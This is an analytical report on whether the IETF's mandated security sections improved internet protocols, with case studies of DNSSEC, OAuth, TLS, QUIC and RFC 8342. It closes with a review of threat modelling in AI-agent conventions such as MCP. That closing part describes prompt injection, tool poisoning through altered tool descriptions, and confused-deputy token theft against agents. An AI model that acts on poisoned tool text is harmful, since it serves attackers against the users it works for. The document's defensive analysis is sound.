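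The classifier's errors may depend on when a document was written, in which case averaging over thousands of documents would not cancel them out. The precision and recall figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about one ordinary paragraph in nine, so a longer RFC would appear to contain more security text even if the extra pages were about something else. The classifier also learned from security sections that all date from 1990 or later, so it may have missed security text in an older style. Both problems would exaggerate the growth. Whitaker and colleagues also counted total words of security text without adjusting for document length.

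The tripling from 319 to 952 words is therefore better evidence that security text increased than of how much. The evidence that authors added material rather than moving it is stronger, because security text outside the section grew along with the section. Even after 2003, two-thirds of the security text was outside the section. Whitaker and colleagues don't treat this as a fault, because a warning next to the feature it concerns may reach a reader who would never turn to the end of the document.

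Density, the share of each section that is about security, fell slightly from 88%. Longer sections tended to contain proportionally more other material. The 88% is less impressive than it looks because the classifier was trained to recognize security text using paragraphs from these same sections.

### How much the mandate caused

The rise from 27% to 94% is the study's most striking result but its weakest evidence for the mandate, because security sections had already become common before they were required. Whitaker and colleagues point out that the share of RFCs with one went from zero to over 90% in a single year before the mandate, and their figures imply that this happened well before 1993. About 1,530 RFCs preceded the mandate, and 27% of them, or roughly 410, had a security section. The first to have one was RFC 1060 and the mandate was RFC 1543, so those 410 must be among at most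 483 documents. On average, then, about 85% of RFCs had a security section during the three and a half years between the two, when including one was voluntary.

Whitaker and colleagues offer two explanations: the mandate formalised an existing consensus, or authors knew it was coming and acted early. The early date favours the first. Postel, who edited the series and co-wrote RFC 1060, may also have encouraged the practice long before he made it a rule. In either case, the mandate can explain only the last few percentage points and why the figure stayed high afterwards.

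The sections, however, grew fourfold in length and covered more topics only after the mandate. While they were voluntary, they averaged 39 words, and RFC 1060's statement that it did not discuss security took eight. This is better evidence that the mandate had an effect, because it required authors to discuss security and the IESG could refuse documents that did not do so adequately.

But by the 1990s, authors had other reasons to write about security. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) describes how the internet's early reliance on trust broke down. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a self-replicating program that disabled over 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of those online. Around the same time, Steve Bellovin published a paper on serious flaws in the internet's core protocols. The web then brought in many users from outside universities,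 and companies wanted to sell things to them. Engineers would probably have written more about security in 1998 than in 1988 whatever the publication rules were.

The statistical method cannot separate these influences. Whitaker and colleagues compared the average for each period with the average for the next. If something rises steadily for decades, the later average will be higher wherever the dividing line falls. The amount of security text rose almost without interruption. Its rank correlation with the year of publication was 0.93, where 1 would mean a rise every year. A stronger test would measure whether growth sped up after October 1993.

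A study could also use a control group. Whitaker and colleagues knew of no other standards body with a similar mandate, and recommended that several adopt one, including the IEEE, which sets the Wi-Fi standards, and the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Those bodies' specifications from the same years could show how much security text grew without a mandate. If it grew nearly as fast there, the mandate would explain little of the growth where it applied.

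The effect of the 2003 guidelines is hard to assess for similar reasons. RFCs were already becoming more elaborate. McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, found that the average time from first draft to publication rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020, and that newer RFCs imposed more requirements on implementers. More can go wrong in a protocol with more requirements, and a longer process gives reviewers more chances to ask for text. Whitaker and colleagues also note that the security text inside the section levelled off at around 250 words "soon after the mandate". If that was before 2003, the guidelines added little to its length.

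The comparison could also understate the guidelines' effect. Ran Atkinson (1997) drafted guidelines with the same title six years before the final version, and Rescorla and Korver's first draft followed in 1999, so some authors in the "before" group may already have been following the advice.

The mandate probably contributed to longer and broader sections, though nobody can say by how much. Compliance also lasted, with 99% of RFCs including a section in the fifteen years after the guidelines. The years when sections were voluntary are perhaps the most informative for a project choosing between a custom and a rule. The custom spread quickly, but the sections averaged 39 words.

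### When authors write the section

An author who writes the security section at the end can still inform readers, but by then the design is harder to change. Whitaker and colleagues therefore also studied the drafts. They matched 125,946 versions to 33,706 proposed documents, of which 6,831 became RFCs, and tracked the six measures from the first version to the last.

All six increased as drafts neared completion, but the averages combine two patterns. In about half the cases, the first version had a little security text and later versions hardly changed it. In the rest, the security text grew, and the longest sections grew considerably towards the end. The density of the sections also converged in the final versions, which Whitaker and colleagues think may be a sign that authors quickly conformed to what the IETF expects.

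Late growth could mean that a reviewer had asked for more, or only that the author had to wait for the working group to design a feature before analysing it. But neither pattern is good evidence that writing the section influenced the design. Showing that would require comparing changes in the security text with changes in the protocol, which these measures do not include.

Successful drafts had longer security sections and more security text than unsuccessful ones at every stage. Whitaker and colleagues favour the explanation that drafts with more security text tend to be more fully developed in general, which is simpler than supposing that good security text helps a draft through the process. Many of the unsuccessful drafts were probably early ideas that their authors abandoned.

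### Wording after 2003

A security section can grow without keeping up with new attacks. McFadden and Mills (2020), in *Textual Analysis Methodology for Security Considerations Sections*, looked for changes in wording after major security incidents. They removed common words from the security sections of RFCs from 2003 to 2019, ranked the rest by frequency for each year, and found "no significant re-wording" over the period.

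Excluding formal requirement terms such as MUST and MAY, the ten most frequent words in 2004 were "security", "key", "authentication", "object", "used", "information", "message", "attack", "access" and "user". Only four of these were still in the top ten in 2019. The new words included "server", "data", "network" and "client", which are equally general, and "xmpp-grid", the name of a single protocol. The ranking is a poor guide to how most authors write, because one protocol's name can reach the top ten for a whole year.

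We also can't learn much about meaning from word frequencies. "Attack" might refer to someone listening on the network in 2004 and to a compromised server in 2019, but the count would be the same. We can't use the results to judge the mandate's effect either, because the period starts ten years after it. The results are compatible with those of Whitaker and colleagues, since authors can write more while using much the same vocabulary. We might even expect this when the official guidance stays the same for sixteen years.

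In *Analyzing Security Considerations*, a set of slides on the same experiment, Mills and McFadden (2020) asked whether the result was counter-intuitive given how much the threats had changed. They had planned a fuller study in which people would read the sections and sort them into types, such as "extensive" and "limited". The study had not started by August 2020, and the IETF now lists their draft as expired. We would probably learn more about the sections' quality by reading a few hundred of them than by counting words in thousands.

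Matt Lewis of NCC Group, a security consultancy, was more critical in *Investigating Potential Security Vulnerability Manifestation through Various Analyses & Inferences* (2021). He examined how RFCs handle security using a graph database, which stores documents and the links between them. He described the security requirements across almost 8,900 RFCs as "arguably" inconsistent, and suggested that this "perhaps" helps explain how vulnerabilities arise in designs and products. The collection includes two decades of RFCs from before anyone wrote security sections, so it would be inconsistent even if the mandate had worked perfectly.

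More recent research has concentrated on individual groups of protocols. *Mind the Gap* (2025) examines DNSSEC, which adds digital signatures to the internet's directory of domain names, and identifies 51 places in 41 RFCs where a clause in one document constrains something that another defines. A security section normally discusses the protocol in its own RFC, so 41 good sections could still miss a problem that arises from a combination of RFCs.

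*The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026) examines RPKI, a system for securing internet routing, and traces software errors to vague or inconsistent passages in the RFCs. Its reviewers cautioned that some developers may have deliberately departed from the text. Vague instructions can occur anywhere in a specification, and a longer security section does not make them clearer. Nobody appears to have repeated the before-and-after comparison that Whitaker and colleagues made in 2019.

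### The boilerplate objection

Authors who have to write a security section can fill it with boilerplate copied from other documents, without thinking about the design. If many did so, the growth in security text would mean very little. McFadden and Mills raised this possibility after counting which RFCs the security sections cited. In 2009 the most cited was RFC 4301, on the security architecture of the Internet Protocol. They thought many authors had probably just referred readers to its security section, and that some might be paying "lip service" to the requirement.

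The most cited RFC in 2004 was RFC 3410, on the Simple Network Management Protocol (SNMP), which operators use to monitor and configure equipment such as routers. For each type of equipment or function, a document called a management information base (MIB) lists the objects that an operator can read or change, such as a traffic counter or the setting that switches a connection off. The IETF provided a ready-made security section for these documents, *Security Guidelines for IETF MIBs*, last changed in May 1999.

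The template has two alternative openings, one for MIBs with settings an operator can change and one for MIBs without them. It then warns that SNMPv1, the first version of the protocol, is not secure by itself and recommends two security features of version 3. It also makes customers responsible for giving access only to people entitled to it.

The template's fixed text for a MIB with changeable settings is about 240 words long. Security sections written between the mandate and the guidelines averaged 170 words, so an author who pasted in the template and added nothing would have exceeded the average length. The pasted text would also score well on density, because almost all of it would count as security text, and its references to IPSec and access control might well match a topic or two. None of the six measures can distinguish copied text from new analysis, and Whitaker and colleagues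 acknowledge that repetition may account for some of the growth. The word rankings may also be affected, since "object" and "access", which the template repeats, were both in the top ten for 2004.

The template also has a blank that every author must fill in, marked "list the objects and state why they are sensitive". Doing so properly means going through the MIB one object at a time and asking what an intruder could learn from each. This produces a short list of assets, which an author working without the template might never have made. Assets are the one part of a threat model that the 2003 guidelines leave out.

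The fixed sentences are useful as well. All MIBs depend on SNMP and share its weaknesses, so it makes sense for them to carry the same warning. According to the template, even on a secure network, SNMPv1 does not control who may read or change the objects. An operator who reads only one MIB document needs to know this, and an author who specialises in printers might not have thought to mention it. A short reference to another RFC, like the one in the time zone draft that Roca reviewed, can be equally reasonable if that RFC covers the subject properly.

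Boilerplate is therefore a serious objection to counting words, and to any rule that authors can satisfy with general statements. It is a weaker objection to a template whose questions can only be answered by examining the particular design. Someone still has to read the answers, but a reviewer can check a list of objects against the MIB much faster than they can judge a free-form essay. A template for agent conventions could work the same way, with a standard warning about prompt injection followed by blanks for listing each piece of outside text that reaches the model and who can write it.

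## Did it make the protocols safer?

Nobody has established whether the 1993 mandate made internet protocols safer. Whitaker and colleagues measured how the text of RFCs changed. They considered more trustworthy products the ultimate goal, but thought it would be "very difficult (if not impossible)" to evaluate whether better security sections lead to such products. The best evidence comes from a few protocols for which we know both what the authors wrote about security and what went wrong. In these cases, security analysis helped most when outsiders did it before publication. Warnings in a finished document often changed little, even when they were correct.

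### Why nobody has measured it directly

A direct study would need to count the flaws in each protocol's design, in the products that implement it and in the way people configure them. Whitaker and colleagues point out that such figures are hard to obtain for a single standard, and that the quality of the programming would distort them. It is also much harder to show that a protocol is secure than to show that it isn't, because one with no known flaws may be sound or may not have been examined closely.

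Researchers mostly attack protocols that many people use, so those protocols tend to have the most known flaws. A good threat model could increase the number of known flaws, because researchers can use it to see which assumptions to test. There is also no good control group, as was the case for the growth in security text.

Individual cases avoid some of these problems, because we can trace a particular warning or omission in the document to its consequences. But we can't learn from them how common those consequences are. They also over-represent failures, since people rarely write papers about protocols that had no incidents.

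### A wrong answer in the required section

Software for managing routers and switches keeps its information in datastores. One might hold the settings the operator wants, and another the settings the equipment is using. RFC 8342, *Network Management Datastore Architecture (NMDA)* (Bjorklund, 2018), defines a general design for these datastores. Its short security section includes the sentence "It has no security impact on the Internet." The rest of the section explains why the usual template for such documents does not apply, and mentions that one kind of label could reveal which protocols a device is running.

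*AIM-SDN*, by Dixit, Doupé and colleagues, disputed this within months. It studied networks in which a central program, the controller, sends rules to all the switches. A rule might allow two computers to communicate for 25 seconds. The switch then dropped the rule, but the controller's datastore of intended settings kept it indefinitely, because the design made no component responsible for deleting it.

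They exploited this in two ways. In one test, they kept adding rules to OpenDaylight, a widely used controller, until it ran out of memory and shut down at about 60,000 rules. In another attack, they relied on the controller resending its stored rules when a switch reconnects. The expired rule came back with its full 25 seconds, so an attacker who could force a switch to reconnect repeatedly could keep a forbidden connection open. The vendors confirmed the vulnerabilities, and three of them received entries in the public catalogue of security flaws.

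Reviewers had considered the security section. The IETF's record of the draft by Bjorklund, Watsen and colleagues (2018) shows that Donald Eastlake reviewed it for the security directorate and marked it "Ready". Kathleen Moriarty, a security area director, entered a DISCUSS, asking why the template's advice on secure connections did not apply and whether anything protected the labels from tampering. She withdrew the objection a day later, after hearing the authors' explanations. Eric Rescorla, co-author of the 2003 guidelines and by then also an area director, entered "No Objection" and commented only on other parts of the text. Moriarty's questions were good, but they concerned an attacker on the network, and an application with permission to add rules could exploit the flaw even over a secure connection.

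The case is weaker evidence against the RFC than it first appears. Dixit and colleagues attacked controllers already on the market, and a better security section in March 2018 could hardly have prevented flaws in existing products. The engineer who shepherded the draft through the IETF had also written in December 2017 that it was unclear when vendors would implement the new design. The gap was arguably in the controllers, because rules that expire come from the protocol between controller and switch, not from RFC 8342. However, the case shows that a flat denial of any security impact can pass a specialist review and a vote by the area directors. Counting words would not have caught it either, since Whitaker and colleagues found the document close to average on most of their measures.

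### DNSSEC and a threat analysis ten years late

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. A program called a resolver, often run by an internet provider, looks up the address for the user and stores it for a while. Anyone who can get the resolver to store a forged address can send users to an impostor's site. DNSSEC's signatures let the resolver detect the forgery.

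The IETF began designing DNSSEC at a meeting in Houston in November 1993, a month after the mandate. The team decided to protect the integrity and origin of DNS data. It declared the data public, so secrecy was out of scope. It did not record which attacks it had in mind or why it had chosen these protections. Atkins and Austein (2004) wrote the threats down in RFC 3833, *Threat Analysis of the Domain Name System (DNS)*. They called the delay a "cart-before-the-horse situation" that had made it difficult to tell whether DNSSEC met its goals. They concluded that it solved real problems and was worth deploying. By then the basic design had been fixed for a decade, so their analysis had little chance of changing it.

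The decision about secrecy later caused trouble. To prove that a name did not exist, DNSSEC revealed the names on either side of it, so anyone could list every name in a domain by repeating the query. Some operators objected, and in 2008 the IETF published an alternative, RFC 5155. If the team had written an analysis in 1993, they might have distinguished looking up one public name from collecting all of them. But they had discussed disclosure, and might have made the same choice anyway.

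Atkins and Austein also warned that DNSSEC did not protect against denial of service and "may in fact make the problem worse", because checking signatures takes work. Twenty years later, *The Harder You Try, The Harder You Fail* (Heftrig, Schulmann and colleagues, 2024) showed how severe the problem could be. Each DNSSEC signature identifies its key partly by a 16-bit tag, which has only 65,536 possible values, so different keys can share one. The standard requires a resolver to try every key that matches, and a later RFC recommends trying every signature as well. An attacker can therefore publish many keys with the same tag and many invalid signatures. Ten of each would require 100 checks, and the full attack forces more than 500,000.

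A single response could multiply a resolver's work by two million and stall it for up to 16 hours, depending on the software. All the DNSSEC-checking software that Heftrig and colleagues tested was vulnerable because it followed the standard. They doubt that anyone can completely fix this flaw in the standard without rethinking the design.

The rule about trying every key dated from 1999, and the IETF kept it when it reissued the DNSSEC standards in 2005, a few months after RFC 3833 appeared. The RFC's warning came in time but was too general to lead anyone to that rule. Atkins and Austein had not estimated how much work one response could cause, and the standard set no limit. Heftrig and colleagues do not find the oversight surprising, because the attack depends on a combination of requirements that even DNS experts could easily miss.

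RFC 3833 also contained a much more specific warning about forged answers. To forge one, an attacker has to match a 16-bit identifier and the resolver's port number. Together these allow about four billion combinations, but Atkins and Austein noted that many resolvers always used the same port, which could leave fewer than 65,536. Heftrig and colleagues recount that many experts regarded predictable ports as a threat, yet vendors fixed them only after Dan Kaminsky demonstrated a practical attack. His demonstration came in 2008, four years after RFC 3833 publicly described the weakness, and vendors then patched their software quickly.

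### OAuth 2.0 and the attacks its threat model missed

OAuth lets one service act on a user's account at another without learning the password, and MCP uses it for access to remote servers. For example, a printing site that needs photographs from a user's online storage sends the user to the storage provider to log in and approve the request. The provider sends the user back with a short-lived code, which the site exchanges for a token that gives it access to the photographs.

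The IETF published OAuth 2.0 in October 2012 and a separate threat model, RFC 6819, three months later. Few protocols have had such a thorough threat model. Its 71 pages cover the threats to each component and list countermeasures. It also assumes a stronger attacker than the 2003 guidelines do, because it allows for two of the three parties to an exchange conspiring against the third.

Fett, Küsters and Schmitz nevertheless found four serious attacks, which they reported in *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0* (2016). They found them by building a detailed mathematical model of browsers, servers and attackers and trying to prove that OAuth was secure within it. One attack exploited how the provider sends the user back to the site. OAuth 2.0 allowed any method of redirection, and one common method makes the browser resend whatever the user last submitted. If that was the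 login form, the printing site received the user's password, which OAuth exists to prevent.

Another attack required a site that accepts several providers, one of them malicious. The attacker makes the site record the malicious provider as the user's choice, while the user logs in at the honest one. The honest provider issues a code, which the site tries to exchange by sending it to the attacker. Every message in this sequence has the correct form. After adding fixes for all four attacks, Fett, Küsters and Schmitz proved that OAuth met their definitions of security.

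In January 2025 the IETF published *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (RFC 9700), by Lodderstedt, Bradley, Fett and colleagues. It extends the 2013 threat model to reflect experience since then, including threats that arose as people used OAuth more widely, and advises against some less secure ways of using the protocol. The update took twelve years, although drafts and fixes circulated in the meantime. The original threat model was incomplete, but it gave later researchers explicit assumptions and defences to improve on.

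A proof about a specification doesn't cover the products built from it. *OAuch* (Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen, 2022) turned the requirements in OAuth's security documents into automatic tests and ran them on 100 providers. *Analyzing the Compliance of OAuth 2.0 Implementations* (Philippaerts) gives an example. The standard forbids a client to use an authorization code more than once, so the tool tries to use one twice and records how the provider responds.

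None of the providers fully mitigated every threat, though a single weakness was enough to miss that standard. Philippaerts and colleagues also checked whether failed tests meant that attacks would work. They chose four types of attack, predicted from the test results which providers were vulnerable, and tried the attacks. The predictions were rarely wrong, with rates of 1.45% for false positives and 1.48% for false negatives. So for those four attacks, ignoring the documented defences left weaknesses that an attacker could use.

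*OAuch* contrasts the formal proof with the new vulnerabilities that keep appearing in popular products. The threat model could not prevent these vulnerabilities, but it helped testers measure them by setting out which threats a provider is supposed to stop. We can't tell how insecure the same providers would have been without the threat model, because they all had access to the same documents.

### TLS before and after its designers invited attack

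Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. The IETF released versions 1.2 and 1.3 after the 1993 mandate, and both discuss security at length. *Reactive and Proactive Standardisation of TLS* (Paterson and van der Merwe, 2016) says that under the older process, the IETF released a version, researchers broke it and the IETF patched it. For TLS 1.3, researchers found flaws and the IETF fixed them before release.

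The older standard, TLS 1.2, shows the limits of documenting a weakness. Published in 2008, it tells implementers how to prevent an attacker from learning secrets by timing a server's responses. It says a small timing difference would remain, but that this is "not believed to be large enough to be exploitable". In 2013 AlFardan and Paterson exploited it in an attack they named *Lucky Thirteen*. TLS 1.2 had identified the right risk but underestimated its size. Disclosure was not enough, because nobody had to measure the risk before publication.

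Work on TLS 1.3 took more than four years and 28 drafts, with Rescorla as editor. Researchers analysed successive drafts, some with proofs on paper and others with software that searches for attacks automatically. In 2016 a team that included van der Merwe examined a proposal to let a client identify itself partway through a connection. They found that an attacker could impersonate the client, and the working group corrected the design. This only required editing a draft, whereas correcting a published version would have meant updating browsers and servers around the world, many of which would have stayed vulnerable for years.

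This is the clearest case for analysis before publication, but TLS had unusual advantages. It protects much of the world's commerce, so finding a flaw in it can make a researcher's reputation. Analysis tools had improved greatly since 2008, and the designers of TLS 1.3 removed many old features that attackers had exploited. Some of the benefit would probably have come from these changes alone. The mandate cannot explain the difference, since it applied to both versions.

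The early analysis missed an attack on TLS 1.3 that Drucker and Gueron described in 2019. It applies when two parties share a secret key in advance and each can act as either client or server. An attacker could send one party's messages back to it, so that the party was talking to itself while believing it had reached the other. The earlier proofs had not covered this case.

### Ten warnings and thirteen versions of QUIC

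QUIC is a newer protocol that carries much of the web's traffic. The IETF published its main specification, RFC 9000, in 2021, with a long security section that describes attacks and proposes defences. In *A Quic(k) Security Overview*, Tatschner, Peters and colleagues (2023) chose ten of these attacks and searched the source code of 13 widely used implementations, and where possible the developers' public discussions, for signs that each project had dealt with them.

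| Attack | Requirement word for the defence | Implementations that addressed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tricking a server into flooding a victim with traffic | SHOULD | 13 |
| Opening a very large number of streams | MUST | 13 |
| Forcing the use of an older version | MUST | 6 |
| Acknowledging packets that never arrived, so that the sender speeds up | MAY | 3 |
| Holding many connections open for as long as possible | SHOULD | 3 |
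| Sending data in fragments that tie up memory | SHOULD | 1 |
| Forging the message that resets a connection | MUST | at most 1 |
| Wasting the other side's processing time with legitimate messages | SHOULD and MAY | none, one in part |
| Inferring the content of messages from their length | none | none |
| Tampering with signals about network congestion | none | all that supported the feature |

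Tatschner and colleagues blame the optional wording for much of this variation. Developers can leave out optional defences. For TCP, the older protocol that QUIC often replaces, they knew how to stop false acknowledgements but left the defence out because it reduced performance. But the wording does not predict the results well. All 13 projects had some protection against flooding, where the requirement was only a SHOULD, while at most one addressed forged resets, where it was a MUST.

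Precise instructions seem to have helped more than general advice. RFC 9000 describes QUIC's built-in mechanism for limiting streams. To prevent flooding, it also limits a server to sending three times as much data as it has received until it has checked the other side's address. Developers can implement and test that limit. By contrast, the RFC advises implementers to guard against wasted processing by tracking how much processing they do "relative to progress", which leaves each project to decide what to count and when to act.

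The method probably exaggerates this pattern. Tatschner and colleagues acknowledge that general precautions are hard to recognise in source code, so their search may have missed defences that had no obvious name. Three of the projects were also developed mostly out of public view. A tick in the table means that developers appeared to know about a problem, but does not guarantee that their defence works.

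Tatschner and colleagues ask whether a complex standard with many implementations leads to an insecure ecosystem, and answer with "an emphatic yes". Their evidence does not quite support this, because they leave open whether the missing defences make QUIC less secure in use. The OAuth study tested the link between missing defences and security by carrying out attacks, but no comparable test supports the QUIC results. The projects may also have improved since 2023.

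The study recommends a shared set of security tests that a project would have to pass before calling itself compliant. Amazon's developers had already started on this for their implementation, s2n-quic, by extracting every MUST, SHOULD and MAY from the relevant RFCs and giving each one a status. Most of the items relevant to the study were marked "unknown".

### When analysis changed the result

TLS 1.3 and DNSSEC differ most clearly in when researchers analyzed their security. Researchers found problems in TLS 1.3 while it was still a draft, whereas Atkins and Austein began with a DNSSEC design that was already ten years old. Requiring a threat model before approval would address this delay, but a requirement that authors could meet after release would mainly produce a better description of problems users already had.

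Independent review also mattered, but the effort varied enormously. RFC 8342's independent security reviewer was assigned on 28 December and returned the review two weeks later. Several teams examined TLS 1.3 for years, and they could build careers on finding flaws. A directorate reviewer gets little reward for finding flaws in a document and has many others to read, so a brief check by an outsider is unlikely to find what those teams found.

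A threat model can reduce the effort this outside work takes. Whitaker and colleagues give the example of 5G mobile networks, whose standards body had no comparable rule. Researchers who analysed the 5G authentication protocol had to read hundreds of pages to work out what it was apparently meant to achieve, and they counted a short statement of those goals among their contributions. The protocol's designers, if they knew their goals, could have written that statement in far less time.

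Documenting a threat also had more effect once someone turned it into a limit or a test. A test can show whether a product follows a rule, but not whether the rule is sufficient. The DNSSEC software would have passed a test of whether it tried every matching key, yet attackers exploited that behaviour. Tests are therefore most useful for known threats, and outside researchers are still needed to find unknown ones.

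Stricter requirements can also backfire. In *SoK*, Fiebig, Lichtblau and colleagues (2016) reviewed why operators so often configure internet services insecurely. They argue that protocols designed to stop every conceivable attack can be so complex that operators leave the protections switched off. But simple protocols with clear warnings have problems too. TFTP, a basic file transfer protocol, has no passwords or encryption, so operators need to keep its servers off the public internet. Fiebig and colleagues found the manuals for the common TFTP servers short, precise and sensible about security, but in 2014 researchers counted more than 600,000 TFTP servers open to the public.

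These cases cannot show how much each factor contributed. TLS 1.3 had early analysis, motivated outsiders and precise requirements all at once, along with far more attention than most protocols get. A less prominent project that adopted the same procedure would probably gain less.

### Whether a security section can mislead

A compulsory security section may do harm by making readers overconfident. A network engineer who checks RFC 8342 for risks will read that it has no impact on the internet's security, and may stop looking. Without the section, the engineer might have asked someone. The IETF's approval makes this worse, because a claim in a published standard carries more authority than the same claim in an email from its authors.

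Candid text can mislead too. The note in TLS 1.2 disclosed the timing difference but also gave implementers a reason to leave it unfixed. A 71-page threat model like OAuth's might lead readers to think it covers every threat. Nobody seems to have studied how often readers draw such conclusions, so we can't say how much damage they do, but the danger is plausible, especially for readers who lack the time or knowledge to check the reasoning.

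However, people can challenge a written claim. Moriarty questioned the security section of RFC 8342 because it stated that the template did not apply. Dixit and colleagues quoted its denial to refute it, and the note in TLS 1.2 pointed researchers to the weakness they later exploited. If the authors had written nothing, they would probably have held the same mistaken beliefs, but the beliefs would have been harder for critics to identify.

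The objection is strongest against a rule that authors can satisfy by stating only a conclusion. "No security impact" should not count unless the authors also state which attackers they considered and what they assumed about everyone else. For RFC 8342, they would have had to consider an application with permission to add settings, and someone might then have asked who was supposed to delete those settings.

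Authors also need to be able to admit that they have not examined something. RFC 1060 did this in one line, which was useless as analysis but could not have reassured anyone. Amazon's list for s2n-quic is better because it marks individual requirements as "unknown", so reviewers know where to start.

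## What do agent conventions say about threats today?

None of the official documents of MCP, A2A, AGENTS.md and Agent Skills contains a complete threat model. MCP comes closest. Its documentation describes about ten attacks, and sometimes the risk that remains after the defence, but most of the attacks concern OAuth, the system MCP uses to control access to remote servers. A2A has a long list of instructions that rarely identify an attacker. Agent Skills has a few sentences about trust in a guide for implementers, and AGENTS.md has none. The security text of all four has little or nothing on prompt injection, the attack most specific to agents.

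### The same questions for all four

The table covers MCP's security principles, authorization rules and best-practices page. For A2A, it covers section 13 of version 1.0, which gathers the protocol's security guidance. For Agent Skills, it covers the specification and the implementers' guide.

| Question | MCP | A2A | AGENTS.md | Agent Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it name assets? | Partly: access tokens, user data, the user's machine | Partly: tasks, credentials, personal data | No | No |
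| Does it name attackers? | Yes, mainly attackers of the authorization system | Rarely | No | One: an untrusted project |
| Does it name trust boundaries? | Yes, between host, clients and servers | Partly, between one caller and another | No | Partly, around project folders |
| Does it list attacks out of scope? | No | No | No | No |
| Does it admit residual risk? | For a few attacks | No | No | No |
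| Does it bind implementers? | MUST and SHOULD, mostly on authorization | MUST and SHOULD throughout | No | Only on the file format |
| Does it cover prompt injection? | A general warning about tool descriptions | No | No | One sentence |

The row on scope may matter most. The IETF's 2003 guidelines require authors to name the attacks they exclude and explain why, and none of the four conventions does this. So a reader can't tell whether prompt injection is missing because the authors consider it the host's problem, have no defence to offer, or didn't think of it. With a one-sentence explanation, a bank's engineers would know whether to build their own protection.

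### MCP's principles and its authorization rules

The overview of MCP's specification contains its general security principles. In the November 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the overview warns that the protocol opens "arbitrary data access and code execution paths", sets out principles on user consent and tool safety, and tells implementers to treat tool descriptions as untrusted. The draft of the July 2026 version kept these principles.

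These principles mostly use a lower-case "must", and by the usual convention only the capitalised words create formal obligations. Some would be impossible to enforce anyway. For example, users "must explicitly consent to and understand" all data access, but no software can guarantee that a user understands it. The advice to distrust tool descriptions is the closest the principles come to addressing tool poisoning, and it is awkward to follow. A model has to read the description of get_weather to know when to use it, so a host that distrusted the description completely could not offer the tool.

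The authorization rules are far more precise. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) uses MUST nearly thirty times under nine headings. Several of these requirements prevent one service from using an OAuth token at another. Suppose an agent connects to a calendar server and an email server. If both accepted the same token, a malicious calendar server could use it to read the user's email. The client therefore has to name the intended server whenever it requests a token. Each server has to reject tokens issued for any other server, and must not pass on a token it has received. This example has most of the parts of a threat model: an asset, an attacker and a defence that a tester can check.

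Dissanayaka (2026) explains in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* that the July 2026 release turned lessons from earlier failures of this kind into binding requirements. MCP's rules repeatedly refer implementers to the security sections of OAuth's documents, which draw on more than a decade of threat modelling and published attacks. MCP's best security text therefore covers authorization, the part of the protocol for which others had already written a threat model.

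Even so, MCP incorporated some of this knowledge late. MCP clients deal with many login providers, so they face the mix-up attack, a malicious-provider attack that Fett, Küsters and Schmitz published in 2016. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the defence among its July 2026 additions. If a response includes the provider's identifier, the client MUST compare it with that of the provider it meant to use.

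The authorization rules also apply only to servers that use authorization. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, notes that MCP makes authorization optional and that many guides and implementations still leave out the rule about naming the intended server, although that rule has been mandatory since June 2025.

### Attacks on the best-practices page

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* is the closest thing to a threat model in the four conventions. Most entries describe an attack step by step, list the possible damage and prescribe countermeasures.

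The first entry is the "confused deputy" attack. Suppose an MCP server gives agents access to a file storage service and uses a single identity with that service for all of them. Ana approves access once, and the storage service leaves a cookie in her browser recording her approval. An attacker registers his own client with the MCP server and sends Ana a link. When she clicks it, the storage service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the MCP server sends the resulting authorization code to an address the attacker chose. He exchanges the code for access to her files. The page lists four conditions, all of which the attack needs, and requires the server to get Ana's consent separately for each client.

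Several attackers described on this page are participants in the protocol, unlike the IETF's standard attacker, who controls only the network. A malicious server can give a client a web address that leads into the client's internal network. Someone can also hide a harmful command in the instructions for installing a local server, so a client with one-click installation MUST show the user the whole command and ask for approval.

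The page also acknowledges that the defence against mix-up attacks gives "no protection against an honest server" that omits its identifier from the response. This gap matters because the July rules only recommend, with a SHOULD, that providers include the identifier. Another entry explains that a program on the user's computer can pose as a legitimate client, and that this is difficult to detect because the user will see the legitimate client's name.

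A full threat model might have improved one entry. The entry advises servers to grant agents as few permissions as possible, partly because users decline requests that list too many. But when a server doesn't specify which permissions a task needs, the client requests every permission the server lists. The page's justification is that a general-purpose client rarely has enough information to choose, and that the user and the provider can decide during the consent process. That is a reasonable compromise, but the page describes it as "following the principle of least privilege", which is hard to reconcile with requesting every permission. Listing the excess permissions as a residual risk would have been clearer.

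None of the page's entries covers prompt injection or tool poisoning. This may be partly because its stated audience is mainly people who implement authorization or operate servers. It is also unclear whether ignoring one of the page's rules breaks conformance, because the page uses MUST freely but is one of the documentation's tutorials, not part of the specification.

### The Security Interest Group

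The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a Security Interest Group whose job includes writing a threat model. Under its charter, the group is to develop and maintain "a shared, layered view of MCP attack surfaces" so that people writing individual proposals have a common starting point. The group also writes and reviews entries for the best-practices page.

The charter covers several subjects that the page leaves out, including how a client should react when a server changes a tool the user has already approved. The charter leaves open whether the change counts as a new version, a reason to ask for approval again, or a security event. An attacker could exploit this uncertainty by offering a harmless tool and poisoning its description after the user approves it.

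However, the group has little power. It checks incoming reports and proposals and passes them to the working group responsible for the subject. Its list of exclusions covers authorization, encrypted connections and tool annotations because other groups handle them, so the list does not define which attacks MCP resists. Anyone may join, and members meet in a monthly call. Only working groups and the core maintainers can sponsor a change to the protocol, and the core maintainers decide whether to accept it. The group resembles the IETF's security directorate, but MCP has no equivalent of the IETF's security area directors, who can block a document.

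### The security statement in every SEP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) already has a rule much like the 1993 mandate. Its *SEP Guidelines* require every proposal to follow a template with a "Security Implications" section, which the author must complete explicitly, "including when there are none". Since the section is part of the proposal, the maintainers can read it before they accept a change. This is better timing than DNSSEC's, whose threat analysis came ten years after its design.

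The rule shares the main weakness of Postel's sentence, because it doesn't specify what the section should contain. An author can satisfy it by stating that there are no implications, without describing an attacker or any assumptions. RFC 8342 contained such a statement, and it passed expert review.

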